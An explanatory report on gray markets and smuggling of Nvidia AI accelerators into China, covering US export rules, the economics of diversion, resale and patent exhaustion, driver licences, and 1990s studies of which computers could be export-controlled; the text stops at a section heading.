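# Gray markets in AI chips and the limits of a manufacturer's control over their use

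## How AI chips are sold, resold and restricted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Companies use accelerators to train and run AI models, and research institutes and armed forces use them for scientific and military computing. The American company Nvidia is the largest designer of these chips.

A gray market is trade in genuine goods outside the channels their maker has authorised. Much of this trade, in goods such as watches, cameras and medicines, is legal, but since October 2022 the US government has required licences to export the most powerful AI accelerators to China. Chinese demand continued, and some buyers turned to brokers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia no longer owned those chips when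 they crossed the border, and in many cases it had never dealt with the people who now run them.

### From designer to user

Nvidia designs the H200, a data-centre accelerator of its Hopper generation, but has no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon and packages each processor with stacks of fast memory. Assemblers then mount eight H200s on one board, connected by links fast enough for them to work on a single problem.

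Nvidia commonly makes its sale at this stage. The buyer is a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which adds ordinary processors, storage, power supplies and cooling, and sells the finished machine under its own name. The server maker may sell directly to the owner of a data centre, or to a distributor, who sells to a smaller reseller, who sells to the owner. Often someone other than the owner uses the machine. A cloud company rents out hours on it to customers who log in remotely, and they may run services on it for their own customers.

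Nvidia has contracts with the factory that supplies it and with the server makers and distributors that buy from it. It generally has less contact with buyers further down the chain, though this varies. The biggest cloud companies negotiate with Nvidia over volumes and delivery dates even when a server maker builds the machines, and Nvidia sells some complete systems itself. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, seems to have bought both from the server maker Aivres and directly from Nvidia, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia staff may also visit the site of an unusually large order to check the installation. A start-up that buys two servers from a local reseller may have no dealings with Nvidia beyond downloading its software.

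Accelerators of this class are mostly shipped inside servers, so the server maker's sales channels matter as much as the chip designer's. A 2025 *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese black market found servers from Supermicro, Dell and Asus for sale.

### Resale, gray trade and diversion

Much of the secondary trade in accelerators is ordinary. A cloud company replaces its Hopper servers with newer ones and sells the old ones to a used-equipment dealer. A start-up fails and its creditors take ownership of its machines. A bank orders more than it needs and sells the surplus unopened. Such resale is lawful as long as the seller could lawfully have supplied the new owner in the first place.

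Unauthorised but lawful trade breaches a contract, or merely goes against the maker's wishes, without breaking a law. Suppose a distributor that has agreed to sell in only one country sells servers to a broker, who ships them to another country where supply is shorter and prices are higher. If neither country forbids the shipment, no crime has been committed, and the maker has only commercial remedies, such as refusing warranty service, dropping the distributor or suing for breach of contract.

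Diversion breaks export law when goods go from the declared buyer or destination to another that needed a licence and did not have one. If the goods cross a border on the way, this is smuggling. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a pass-through company, which sent them on to China. The first sale in such a chain looks like any other because the firm named on the order can legally buy the goods.

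These labels apply to transactions, so the same server can be sold lawfully in Taiwan, shipped unlawfully out of Malaysia, and then listed openly by a shop in Shenzhen. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and in July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising them on online marketplaces. US controls also cover transfers inside a foreign country, so a Shenzhen dealer can break American law with a sale that is legal in China. The US government can do little about it unless the dealer travels abroad or depends on companies that fear US penalties.

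### Dual use

Military and civilian users can run their work on the same AI accelerators, which complicates export control. An AI company can use a server with eight H200s to train a chatbot, which mainly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers and adjusting the model a little after each pass. A weather service can use the same server to divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate how heat, air and moisture move between neighbouring boxes. A weapons laboratory can simulate a warhead in much the same way, with boxes that hold metal and explosive. The H200 suits all of this work because it has circuits both for the low-precision arithmetic of AI training and for the 64-bit arithmetic that physical simulation usually needs. The owner can switch from one job to another by loading different software.

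The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, describes its military concerns mainly in terms of AI models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies controls partly on the ground that models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a customer, because BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat. But a recommender system can run on the same chips that train a frontier model. The exemption therefore depends entirely on how the customer uses the chips, which is what a seller is least able to see.

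### How the US rules work

BIS starts with a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above fall into the most tightly controlled class. Some smaller chips do too if they have enough performance per square millimetre, because otherwise a designer could split one forbidden chip into several permitted ones. TPP takes no account of memory speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had a TPP of just under 2,400 but very fast memory, which made it much better at running finished AI models than you would expect from its TPP.

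Whether a chip above the line needs a licence depends partly on where it is going. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in BIS's Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews some licence applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban, and others case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Since November 2026 exporters have also needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

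Other controls depend on who the customer is, whatever the destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence, and Huawei has been on it since 2019. For advanced chips, a headquarters test also treats a company as Chinese wherever it operates if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence, just as its parent in Shanghai would. The test dates from 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). End-use controls depend on what the chips will be used for, and can apply even when the buyer and country are unobjectionable.

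The United States claims authority over an H200 chip even when it is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the US. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law applies to goods made abroad directly with certain US technology or software. It covers the first export, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products with little American content, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not allow that exemption under its newest control, on data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A covered chip stays covered inside a foreign server, and a later owner who changes its use may need a licence even if that owner had no part in the original sale. In practice, the control depends on each new owner knowing about it and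 choosing to comply.

A seller's liability often depends on what the seller knew. Someone who ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil fine whatever they believed. But if the declared buyer is a data centre in Norway, for example, that will in fact serve a Chinese company, the seller needs a licence only if they have knowledge of the forbidden use. US regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a seller's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of new ones. Sellers therefore can't protect themselves by not asking questions. BIS now also expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. A seller who asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has generally not broken the knowledge-based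 rules, even though the chips still go to a forbidden use.

### The rules since October 2022

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department places export controls on advanced chips bound for China | Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | It tightens and widens them; the headquarters test follows on 17 November | Epoch AI, BIS |
| April 2025 | It adds a licence requirement for the H20 | Epoch AI |
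| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction; China later restricts H20 imports itself | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips for China move to case-by-case review | BIS |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | Rules now in force: a control on data centres that serve Chinese firms, and licences for five more countries | BIS |

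The 2022 US export rule restricted chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The 2023 rule removed link speed as a criterion, and Nvidia responded with the H20. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025, with as much computing power as 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

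The government, by contrast, loosened its restrictions on the H200. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The rule that followed set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The H200 is under that ceiling, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is not. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that the easier review covers only exports from the United States, after independent laboratory testing there, and that re-exports and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An H200 from Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and on entry it incurs a 25 per cent tariff.

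Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, but didn't say why. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's sales figure seems too low for that many chips, since $2.4 billion buys only 120,000 even at $20,000 each. Perhaps many of the chips came in earlier quarters, or Nvidia had not yet booked them as sales, or the count is too high. Whatever the explanation, the obstacle by then was China's import restrictions.

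The guidance of May 2026 came out of a muddle. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. That left exporters unsure which older requirements had survived. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS was answering questions about whether the headquarters test still applied. It did, although data centres that already held unlicensed chips could go on using them until further notice. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers told the *South China Morning Post* that the document was more a clarification than a new curb, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

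BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give companies from China, another embargoed country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced design as uncontrolled when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

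Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the main disputes to include the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

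## Economic and legal reasons a maker loses control after the sale

A gray market needs a difference in price. If a server costs $300,000 in Singapore and a buyer in Shenzhen will pay $500,000, somebody has a reason to move it, and will weigh the gap against the trouble and the risk. The trade pays when

*S* − *B* > *C* + *q* × *L*

The trader buys at price *B* and sells at price *S*. Moving the goods costs *C*, which can include freight, brokers' fees, a shell company and forged papers. The trader gets caught with probability *q* and then loses *L*, which is made up of the goods, any fine, and the value they place on staying out of prison. In lawful gray trade, *L* may be no more than a lost dealership.

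### Who can change the terms

Nvidia has the most influence over *B* because it sets the first price. In many gray markets, setting that price gives the maker a strong way to limit resale. The luxury group LVMH, for example, chose to charge the same price everywhere, according to *Competing With Gray Markets*, a guide for managers by Antia, Bergen and Dutta in MIT Sloan Management Review. With no price gap between countries, a trader has nothing to earn. But the price gap for AI chips in China comes mainly from export controls, so Nvidia could close it only by charging everyone what a buyer in Shenzhen pays.

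Governments have more influence over *S*. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, at least at first, when Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025. Nvidia can lower *S* a little by making a diverted machine less useful. Its spokesperson told Fortune that it provides no service or support for such systems (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Buyers lower *S* whenever they find a substitute, such as a Chinese chip or a rented server abroad.

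Makers and governments can raise *C* and *q* by checking customers more carefully and paying for investigators. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce for export controls. Buyers can lower *C* again by doing some of the work themselves. When a Chinese appliance company wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, a broker in Malaysia had it set up a Malaysian shell company with no visible link to the parent, according to The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*.

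### Two deals worked through

Epoch AI lists purchase and resale figures for two deals. In the first, a trader showed *New York Times* reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to mainland China, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Epoch AI puts the purchase price at about $50 million. In the second, a person whom Epoch AI lists only as Mike handled 4,800 chips, which were bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million.

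To find the probability of capture at which each deal stops paying, set the two sides of the inequality equal and solve for *q*:

*q* = (*S* − *B* − *C*) ÷ *L*

Suppose moving the chips costs 10 per cent of the purchase price, and a trader who gets caught loses the whole shipment before the buyer pays. Then *L* is at least *S*. Now suppose the trader also pays a fine of twice the purchase price. BIS imposed a penalty on that scale in February 2026, when it fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chip-making equipment to China.

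| | 2,000 chips | 4,800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| Resale price per chip | $51,500 | $47,900 |
| Margin per chip | $26,500 | $10,400 |
| Margin after moving costs | $24,000 | $6,700 |
| Break-even *q*, loss of the goods only | 47% | 14% |
| Break-even *q*, loss of the goods and a fine | 24% | 5% |

For example, the calculation for the first deal with a fine, in millions of dollars, is (103 − 50 − 5) ÷ (103 + 100), or about 24 per cent.

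The resale prices look sound because both are close to $50,000 per chip, the price in the appliance company's $120 million order for 2,400 chips. The first purchase price is less certain, because Epoch AI's column gives the original manufacturer's price, and the trader may have paid more to an earlier broker. It does fit a sale described by The Wire China, in which Hao Global bought 60 H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per chip if every board held eight. But if the Chinese buyer's $103 million paid for complete servers rather than boards, some of the apparent margin is the price of the other parts.

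Epoch AI estimates that investigators and journalists eventually detect between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power, with a median guess of 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the first deal is profitable if the trader risks only the goods, and roughly breaks even if the trader also risks the fine. The second deal loses money either way. Mike went ahead, so he presumably expected much better odds. He may have been right to expect them, because Epoch AI's figure includes cases discovered long after delivery. A trader who has already been paid no longer has the goods at stake, and if no court can reach the trader, *L* is close to zero.

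Several people usually share the profit from a gray-market sale. An American exporter who could go to prison needs a large cut, while a dealer in Shenzhen can accept a small one, and a shell company with no assets cannot pay a fine. The sale goes ahead if each participant expects to profit given their own estimate of the risk, so the total penalty in the statute is a poor guide to whether it will happen.

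These deals look small beside recent prices. Chinese traders told the *Financial Times* that black-market prices for Nvidia's chips had more than doubled by June 2026 (TechNews, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). Six months earlier, a server with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200, had cost 4 million yuan (roughly $0.6 million). In November, Nvidia imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad, and the black-market price reached $2.8 million (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Later that month, Ferreira found prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026).

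An eight-chip server bought for $0.6 million and sold for $3.4 million yields a margin of about $350,000 per chip. Under the same assumptions, including the fine, the trade would be profitable until the chance of capture reached about 60 per cent. The $3.4 million is an asking price, and some sellers may not get it. High prices also don't show that more chips are getting through, since a crackdown that cuts supply raises prices too. But sellers earn far more on each chip that gets through than they did in 2024, so enforcement has to keep improving just to deter the same people.

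### What other industries learned about enforcement

In the inequality, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of capture. Dealers in ordinary gray markets don't seem to behave that way. *How does enforcement deter gray market incidence?* (2006), by Antia, Bergen, Dutta and Fisher, combined a field survey of manufacturers with an experiment, and found that manufacturers deterred gray marketing only when they made punishment certain and fast as well as severe.

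A maker's fines may not deter dealers from supplying a gray market. In the late 1990s, brokers bought cars from dealers in Vancouver and drove them to Seattle, where prices were higher. When General Motors caught a Canadian dealer selling to brokers, it charged the dealer the difference between the Canadian and American invoice prices. If a dealer had kept that whole difference, the fine would have cancelled the profit only on the cars GM caught, so selling to brokers would still have been profitable unless GM caught nearly every car. Dealers actually shared the gain with the brokers, so the fine exceeded their profit on the cars GM caught, but even a larger fine would not deter a dealer who expected never to be caught.

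Detection is expensive, and traders adapt to it. When the software company Lotus tracked its packages by serial number in the late 1980s, gray marketers defaced the numbers. When Puma put tracking fibres in the laces of its running shoes, gray marketers sold the shoes without laces. Some of the leakage also comes from makers' own employees. Antia, Bergen and Dutta describe sales staff at computer and phone makers who sold into the gray market to meet quotas. Presumably for that reason, Hewlett-Packard assigned an audit team separate from its sales and marketing groups to look for odd sales patterns.

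Export enforcement is slow, and a trader keeps earning until somebody acts. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Fortune that most investigations take years to develop. In that time, a smuggler can complete many deals and dissolve the companies that made them.

It is unclear how far the 2006 findings apply to smuggling. The survey covered manufacturers, who can report only the violations they noticed. The typical offender was a distributor with a business to protect, whereas smugglers may have little to lose commercially but face prison. The finding on the severity of penalties may be weaker for people who fear jail. Because penalties don't deter people who are confident of avoiding them, the finding on detection seems more likely to apply.

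### Where used machines come from

Designers release new accelerators every year or two, but the old ones keep working for much longer. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can often do more work by replacing its machines before they wear out. The old machines are still useful to buyers with cheaper power, smaller models or no access to new chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Chinese buyers were paying up to $82,000 for five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100, three times the earlier price. Other buyers were repurposing gaming cards.

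The second-hand market for IT equipment is older than AI chips. Brokers and refurbishers began trading in servers and routers during the shortages of the late 1990s, according to *Relicensing as a Secondary Market Strategy* (Oraiopoulos, Ferguson and Toktay, 2007). After the dot-com bust, barely used equipment from failed companies went on sale at large discounts. By 2002, 77 per cent of the 187 IT executives in a magazine survey were buying second-hand equipment.

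Like a bust, a change in the law can put machines on the resale market. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale after the US restricted remote access in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). GPU Mart, a market participant, attributed the surge to the rule. That is plausible, because a data centre that can no longer serve its Chinese customers may have more machines than it needs. The rule may therefore have reduced Chinese users' remote access to the chips while increasing the number they could buy through resale.

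### Charging for resale

Some equipment makers have tried to control the second-hand trade through software. A used Cisco router was worth little without Cisco's software, which customers weren't allowed to transfer with the machine. Cisco later sold new licences to buyers of used routers, at a substantial price. Critics accused Sun Microsystems, then a leading server maker, of setting its relicensing fees so high that a refurbished machine cost as much as a new one. IBM and Hewlett-Packard charged small fees and offered inspection and maintenance, which supported the resale value of their equipment.

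In 2012, Oraiopoulos and colleagues published a model to find out which resale policy earns a maker more. In the first of its two periods, the maker sells new machines. In the second, a refurbisher buys some of them from their owners, repairs them and sells them in competition with the maker's new ones, paying the maker a fee for each. A high fee protects sales of new machines, but a low fee makes used machines worth more, so first buyers who expect to resell will pay more for a new one.

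The maker does better by allowing a used market if refurbishing is cheap and customers consider resale value when they buy. If customers ignore resale value, shutting down the used market is the best policy under a much wider range of conditions. When refurbishers compete more, the maker cuts its fee but earns higher profits, because their bidding raises the resale value of its machines.

A chip designer may have good commercial reasons to want an active used market, whether or not it could stop one. Most buyers of AI servers are large companies whose accountants consider resale value, so the model's case of forward-looking customers probably fits them better. The model is less useful for understanding smuggling, because it assumes that the maker collects its fee on every refurbished machine. The maker can do that only if it knows about the sale or the machine is useless without the licence.

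### What the maker's rights are after a sale

An accelerator contains many patented inventions, but in the United States Nvidia can't use its patents to stop unauthorised resellers. Although a patent lets its owner stop other people from selling the invention, the owner's patent rights in an item end when the owner sells it. Lawyers call this exhaustion. The equivalent in copyright law is the first-sale doctrine.

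In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that copyright's first-sale doctrine also covers copies lawfully made abroad. Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand, had his family and friends buy textbooks there, where they were cheaper, and resold them in the United States. The publisher sued him for infringement and lost.

The U.S. Supreme Court's patent case *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017) concerned printer cartridges. Lexmark offered a discount of about 20 per cent to customers who agreed to use a cartridge once and return the empty only to Lexmark, and it fitted those cartridges with a microchip to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empties, got round the microchip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights the moment it sold each cartridge, however clear the restriction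 in its contract. Any rights it kept were "a matter of the contracts with its purchasers, not the patent law".

The Court also held, by 7 votes to 1, that a sale abroad exhausts US patent rights in the same way. Justice Ginsburg disagreed on this point, arguing that a US patent gives no protection abroad, so a foreign sale should not exhaust it. Her view would have let Nvidia block US imports of chips it had sold in Taiwan, but not a shipment from Malaysia to China, where a US patent has no force.

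Exhaustion rules vary by country, and makers sometimes win elsewhere. Levi Strauss used European trade-mark law to stop the British supermarket Tesco from selling gray-market jeans. But such a suit works only against a defendant with shops, a known address and a reason to obey the court.

### Why contracts stop at the first buyer

Nvidia can still sue a distributor that breaks its contract, or stop supplying it. But the broker who bought from the distributor made no promise to Nvidia, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it.

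A maker can try to bind later buyers by requiring each buyer to impose the same terms on the next. This works until one buyer leaves them out. Nvidia would then usually have a claim against its own distributor, even though someone else committed the breach several sales later. A later buyer who knowingly encouraged a breach might be liable for interfering with the contract, but Nvidia would have to prove what that buyer knew. Courts also normally award damages for the loss a breach caused, and a maker that was paid full price for its chips may struggle to prove a loss.

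Nvidia would keep more control if it leased its chips, because a sale triggers exhaustion and a lessee would have to return the machines. Oraiopoulos and colleagues cite research by the economist Michael Waldman, who argued that IBM, Xerox and United Shoe leased their machines largely to eliminate the second-hand market. All three companies ended up in prominent antitrust cases. Under a lease, Nvidia would also have to finance the machines and bear their loss in value as they aged. A lease also doesn't physically keep a server in place, and a lessee willing to smuggle it might not return it.

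### The GeForce licence

Software gives a maker another chance to set conditions, because each new owner of a chip needs a driver, the program through which a computer operates it. Under an older licence for its GeForce gaming cards, Nvidia sells the hardware, but the software "is not sold, and instead is only licensed for use". Anyone who downloads the driver has to accept the licence, so Nvidia has a direct agreement even with a third or fourth owner it has never dealt with.

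Nvidia used this agreement in late 2017 to keep gaming cards out of data centres, adding a clause that barred customers from deploying the GeForce driver there except for blockchain processing. Some data centres had been using GeForce cards instead of Nvidia's more expensive professional ones, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) interpreted the clause as a way to make them buy the professional cards. An owner who broke the clause would still own the card but would have no right to run Nvidia's driver on it.

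The clause in Nvidia's licence against using GeForce drivers in datacenters had gaps from the start. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* pointed out that it covered only drivers released after the change, so owners could keep using older ones. Nvidia also hadn't defined "datacenter", so it was unclear how many machines in an office server room would count. The February 2025 version of the licence drops the blockchain exception but still doesn't define the term. It also lets Nvidia ask users for information to verify compliance, and users promise to obey US export law. A user who breaks any term automatically loses the licence and must destroy all copies of the software.

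Breaching the driver's license doesn't stop the driver from working. To enforce the license, Nvidia has to find out about the breach, identify the user and then bring a claim, normally before an arbitrator in California. That may worry an American cloud company, which has a reputation and other business with Nvidia to protect, but it is unlikely to worry a firm in Shenzhen that has already bought smuggled hardware.

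Nvidia can design its software to enforce a licence, as it does with its virtual-GPU software, which lets virtual machines use its chips. A virtual machine starts at full speed, but if it fails to obtain a licence, its performance begins to drop after 20 minutes. Nvidia could in principle put similar limits in a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. Lexmark tried this kind of control with a microchip in its toner cartridges, but remanufacturers found a way around it.

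### Why export law follows the chip

Export law applies without a trader's consent, so the US rules on re-exports and transfers can bind a fourth owner as well as the first. Patent exhaustion is no defence. It limits what a patent holder can demand after a sale, but the government's power to control exports doesn't depend on the patent. Because that power belongs to the government, Nvidia cannot waive an export restriction for a favoured customer or bring a prosecution itself.

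Prosecutors can charge people who never had a contract with the chip's designer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a defendant named Yuan, who allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics company handle and store Nvidia chips and discussed giving US authorities false information about the final customer. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million on a charge of conspiring to violate export law.

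A $1 million fine on a deal for 2,000 chips would come to $500 per chip, compared with a margin of about $24,000 per chip in the example above. The deterrent therefore comes almost entirely from the prison sentence and any forfeiture of the goods or proceeds. Yuan was in custody when the department announced the case, but dealers in Shenzhen are mostly out of the department's reach. According to Stan, one vendor there told the *South China Morning Post* that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

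## The 1990s studies of which computers could be controlled

Some machines may not be worth trying to control if prosecutors can't reach most dealers. The US government faced this question in the early 1990s, when office workstations began to catch up with supercomputers. Supercomputer makers sold a few very expensive machines directly to customers they knew, while workstation makers sold thousands, often through dealers.

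Export officials rated computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, the rating came from a formula based on the hardware and the length of the numbers it handled, so officials could calculate it without running a program. An office computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common processor in 1998, rated about 408 Mtops. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer above 195 Mtops as a supercomputer, which most countries could import only with security safeguards. They raised the limit to 1,500 a few years later, after workstation makers complained that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies.

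The Commerce and Defense departments then commissioned a study to find a limit they could defend. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed one in *Building on the Basics*, along with a method for updating it every year. They had only about three months for the work, which Stanford University published in November 1995.

### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if three premises hold:

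- There are problems of great importance to national security that nobody can solve properly without such computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The policy makes sense only if the computers are needed for something dangerous and a hostile country could use them, and it can be carried out only if the computers can be controlled. The researchers thought all three premises had held during the Cold War and still held in 1995, though less strongly. They left it largely to the intelligence agencies to say which countries could make use of the machines.

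To turn the premises into a number, Goodman and colleagues looked for a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get whatever the export rules say, either by building it or by buying a Western model that vendors can't keep track of. A limit below that level would burden American companies without denying anyone much. India had built a supercomputer in 1992 by linking 64 commercially available processors, but by 1995 Western workstations had overtaken nearly everything that India, Russia and China had built. Goodman and colleagues therefore based the lower bound on two American products, the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge, in which many processors shared one memory.

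The upper bound depends on what military users need. Goodman and colleagues asked scientists and engineers for the least powerful computer that would do their job, which was not how they usually thought about computers. The engineers designing the F-22 fighter used faster machines as they became available, but they could have managed with less than a supercomputer. The minimum matters for export control because a foreign engineer with that much computing power can do the work too. The upper bound is therefore set by the least demanding military application that needs more computing power than uncontrollable computers provide. If the government set the limit higher, foreign buyers could get computers powerful enough for that application.

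They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found two groups of applications above the mid-1995 bound. Research and development applications, including work on radar images and underwater acoustic sensors, started at about 7,000 Mtops. Military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and detailed weather forecasting, started at about 10,000.

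With a limit of 5,000 to 7,000 Mtops, the government would have lost control of very few additional applications, and the limit might have lasted through 1996. With a limit between 7,000 and 10,000, it would also have lost control of the radar and acoustic work, for little commercial gain. Above 10,000, it would also have lost control of military weather prediction and some simulations of nuclear blasts.

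Most military computing was already beyond the reach of controls. Of roughly 600 research, design and testing applications, a large number needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Nuclear weapons and code-breaking had been two of the main reasons for controlling computers during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues concluded that computer controls would do little or nothing to stop a country from developing a first-generation nuclear weapon. Code-breakers could spread their work over many ordinary machines.

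The upper bound was based on limited evidence. The researchers had time to interview only a small fraction of users, all of them American, and they acknowledged that foreign scientists with poor hardware might have found more efficient methods. More efficient programs need less computing power, so the true upper bound may have been lower than the researchers thought.

### What makes a computer hard to control

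Goodman and colleagues defined controllability as a matter of degree. A computer is controllable if officials and vendors can monitor and regulate it at a tolerable cost. The tolerable cost depends partly on how dangerous the computer would be in the wrong hands. They named six factors that affect controllability.

Small computers are harder to control because they are easier to move, whereas the largest ones need special rooms, power supplies and liquid cooling. Older computers are also harder to control because owners replace them and may sell them. One supercomputer vendor said that customers removed half of its systems within four years of installation. Once a machine has been resold, the vendor may not know where it is or who is using it.

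Scalability is the ease with which an owner can make a computer more powerful. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor PowerChallenge for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could legally import the smaller version and add processors later. Supercomputer vendors relied on their service engineers as "eyes and ears" at customers' sites, but owners who could plug in a processor board themselves didn't need to call an engineer.

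Any vendor can keep track of a dozen machines, but not realistically of tens of thousands. Vendors' estimates of the point at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand. Selling through dealers makes tracking harder still, because no single company follows a machine from the factory to the user. A low entry price also increases the number of potential buyers. Goodman and colleagues put an important threshold at about $500,000, below which many universities and corporate departments could buy a computer from their own budgets.

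Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they still knew where nearly all of their machines were, but they couldn't know how many processors the owners had added since delivery. The two products that set the lower bound therefore counted as uncontrollable mainly because they were easy to upgrade. It was still largely a prediction that vendors would lose track of the machines themselves.

Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after its maker first ships it. By then many customers have one, a new model is replacing it, and a second-hand market is forming. Their figure for 1997 was therefore the performance of machines that were just coming onto the market in 1995. They admitted that two years might be too long for some models, because workstation makers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in that time. If those models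 became uncontrollable after only one year, the lower bound would rise a year sooner, and a limit below 7,000 would be out of date during 1996.

The studies excluded clusters, which are groups of separate computers working together over a network. A cluster of ordinary workstations could not be controlled, because none of its parts could be. But the networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, so clusters did badly at tasks such as weather prediction, in which processors constantly exchange results. Excluding them was reasonable in 1995, but it meant that any improvement in networks could make the lower bound inaccurate.

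### The auditors' criticisms

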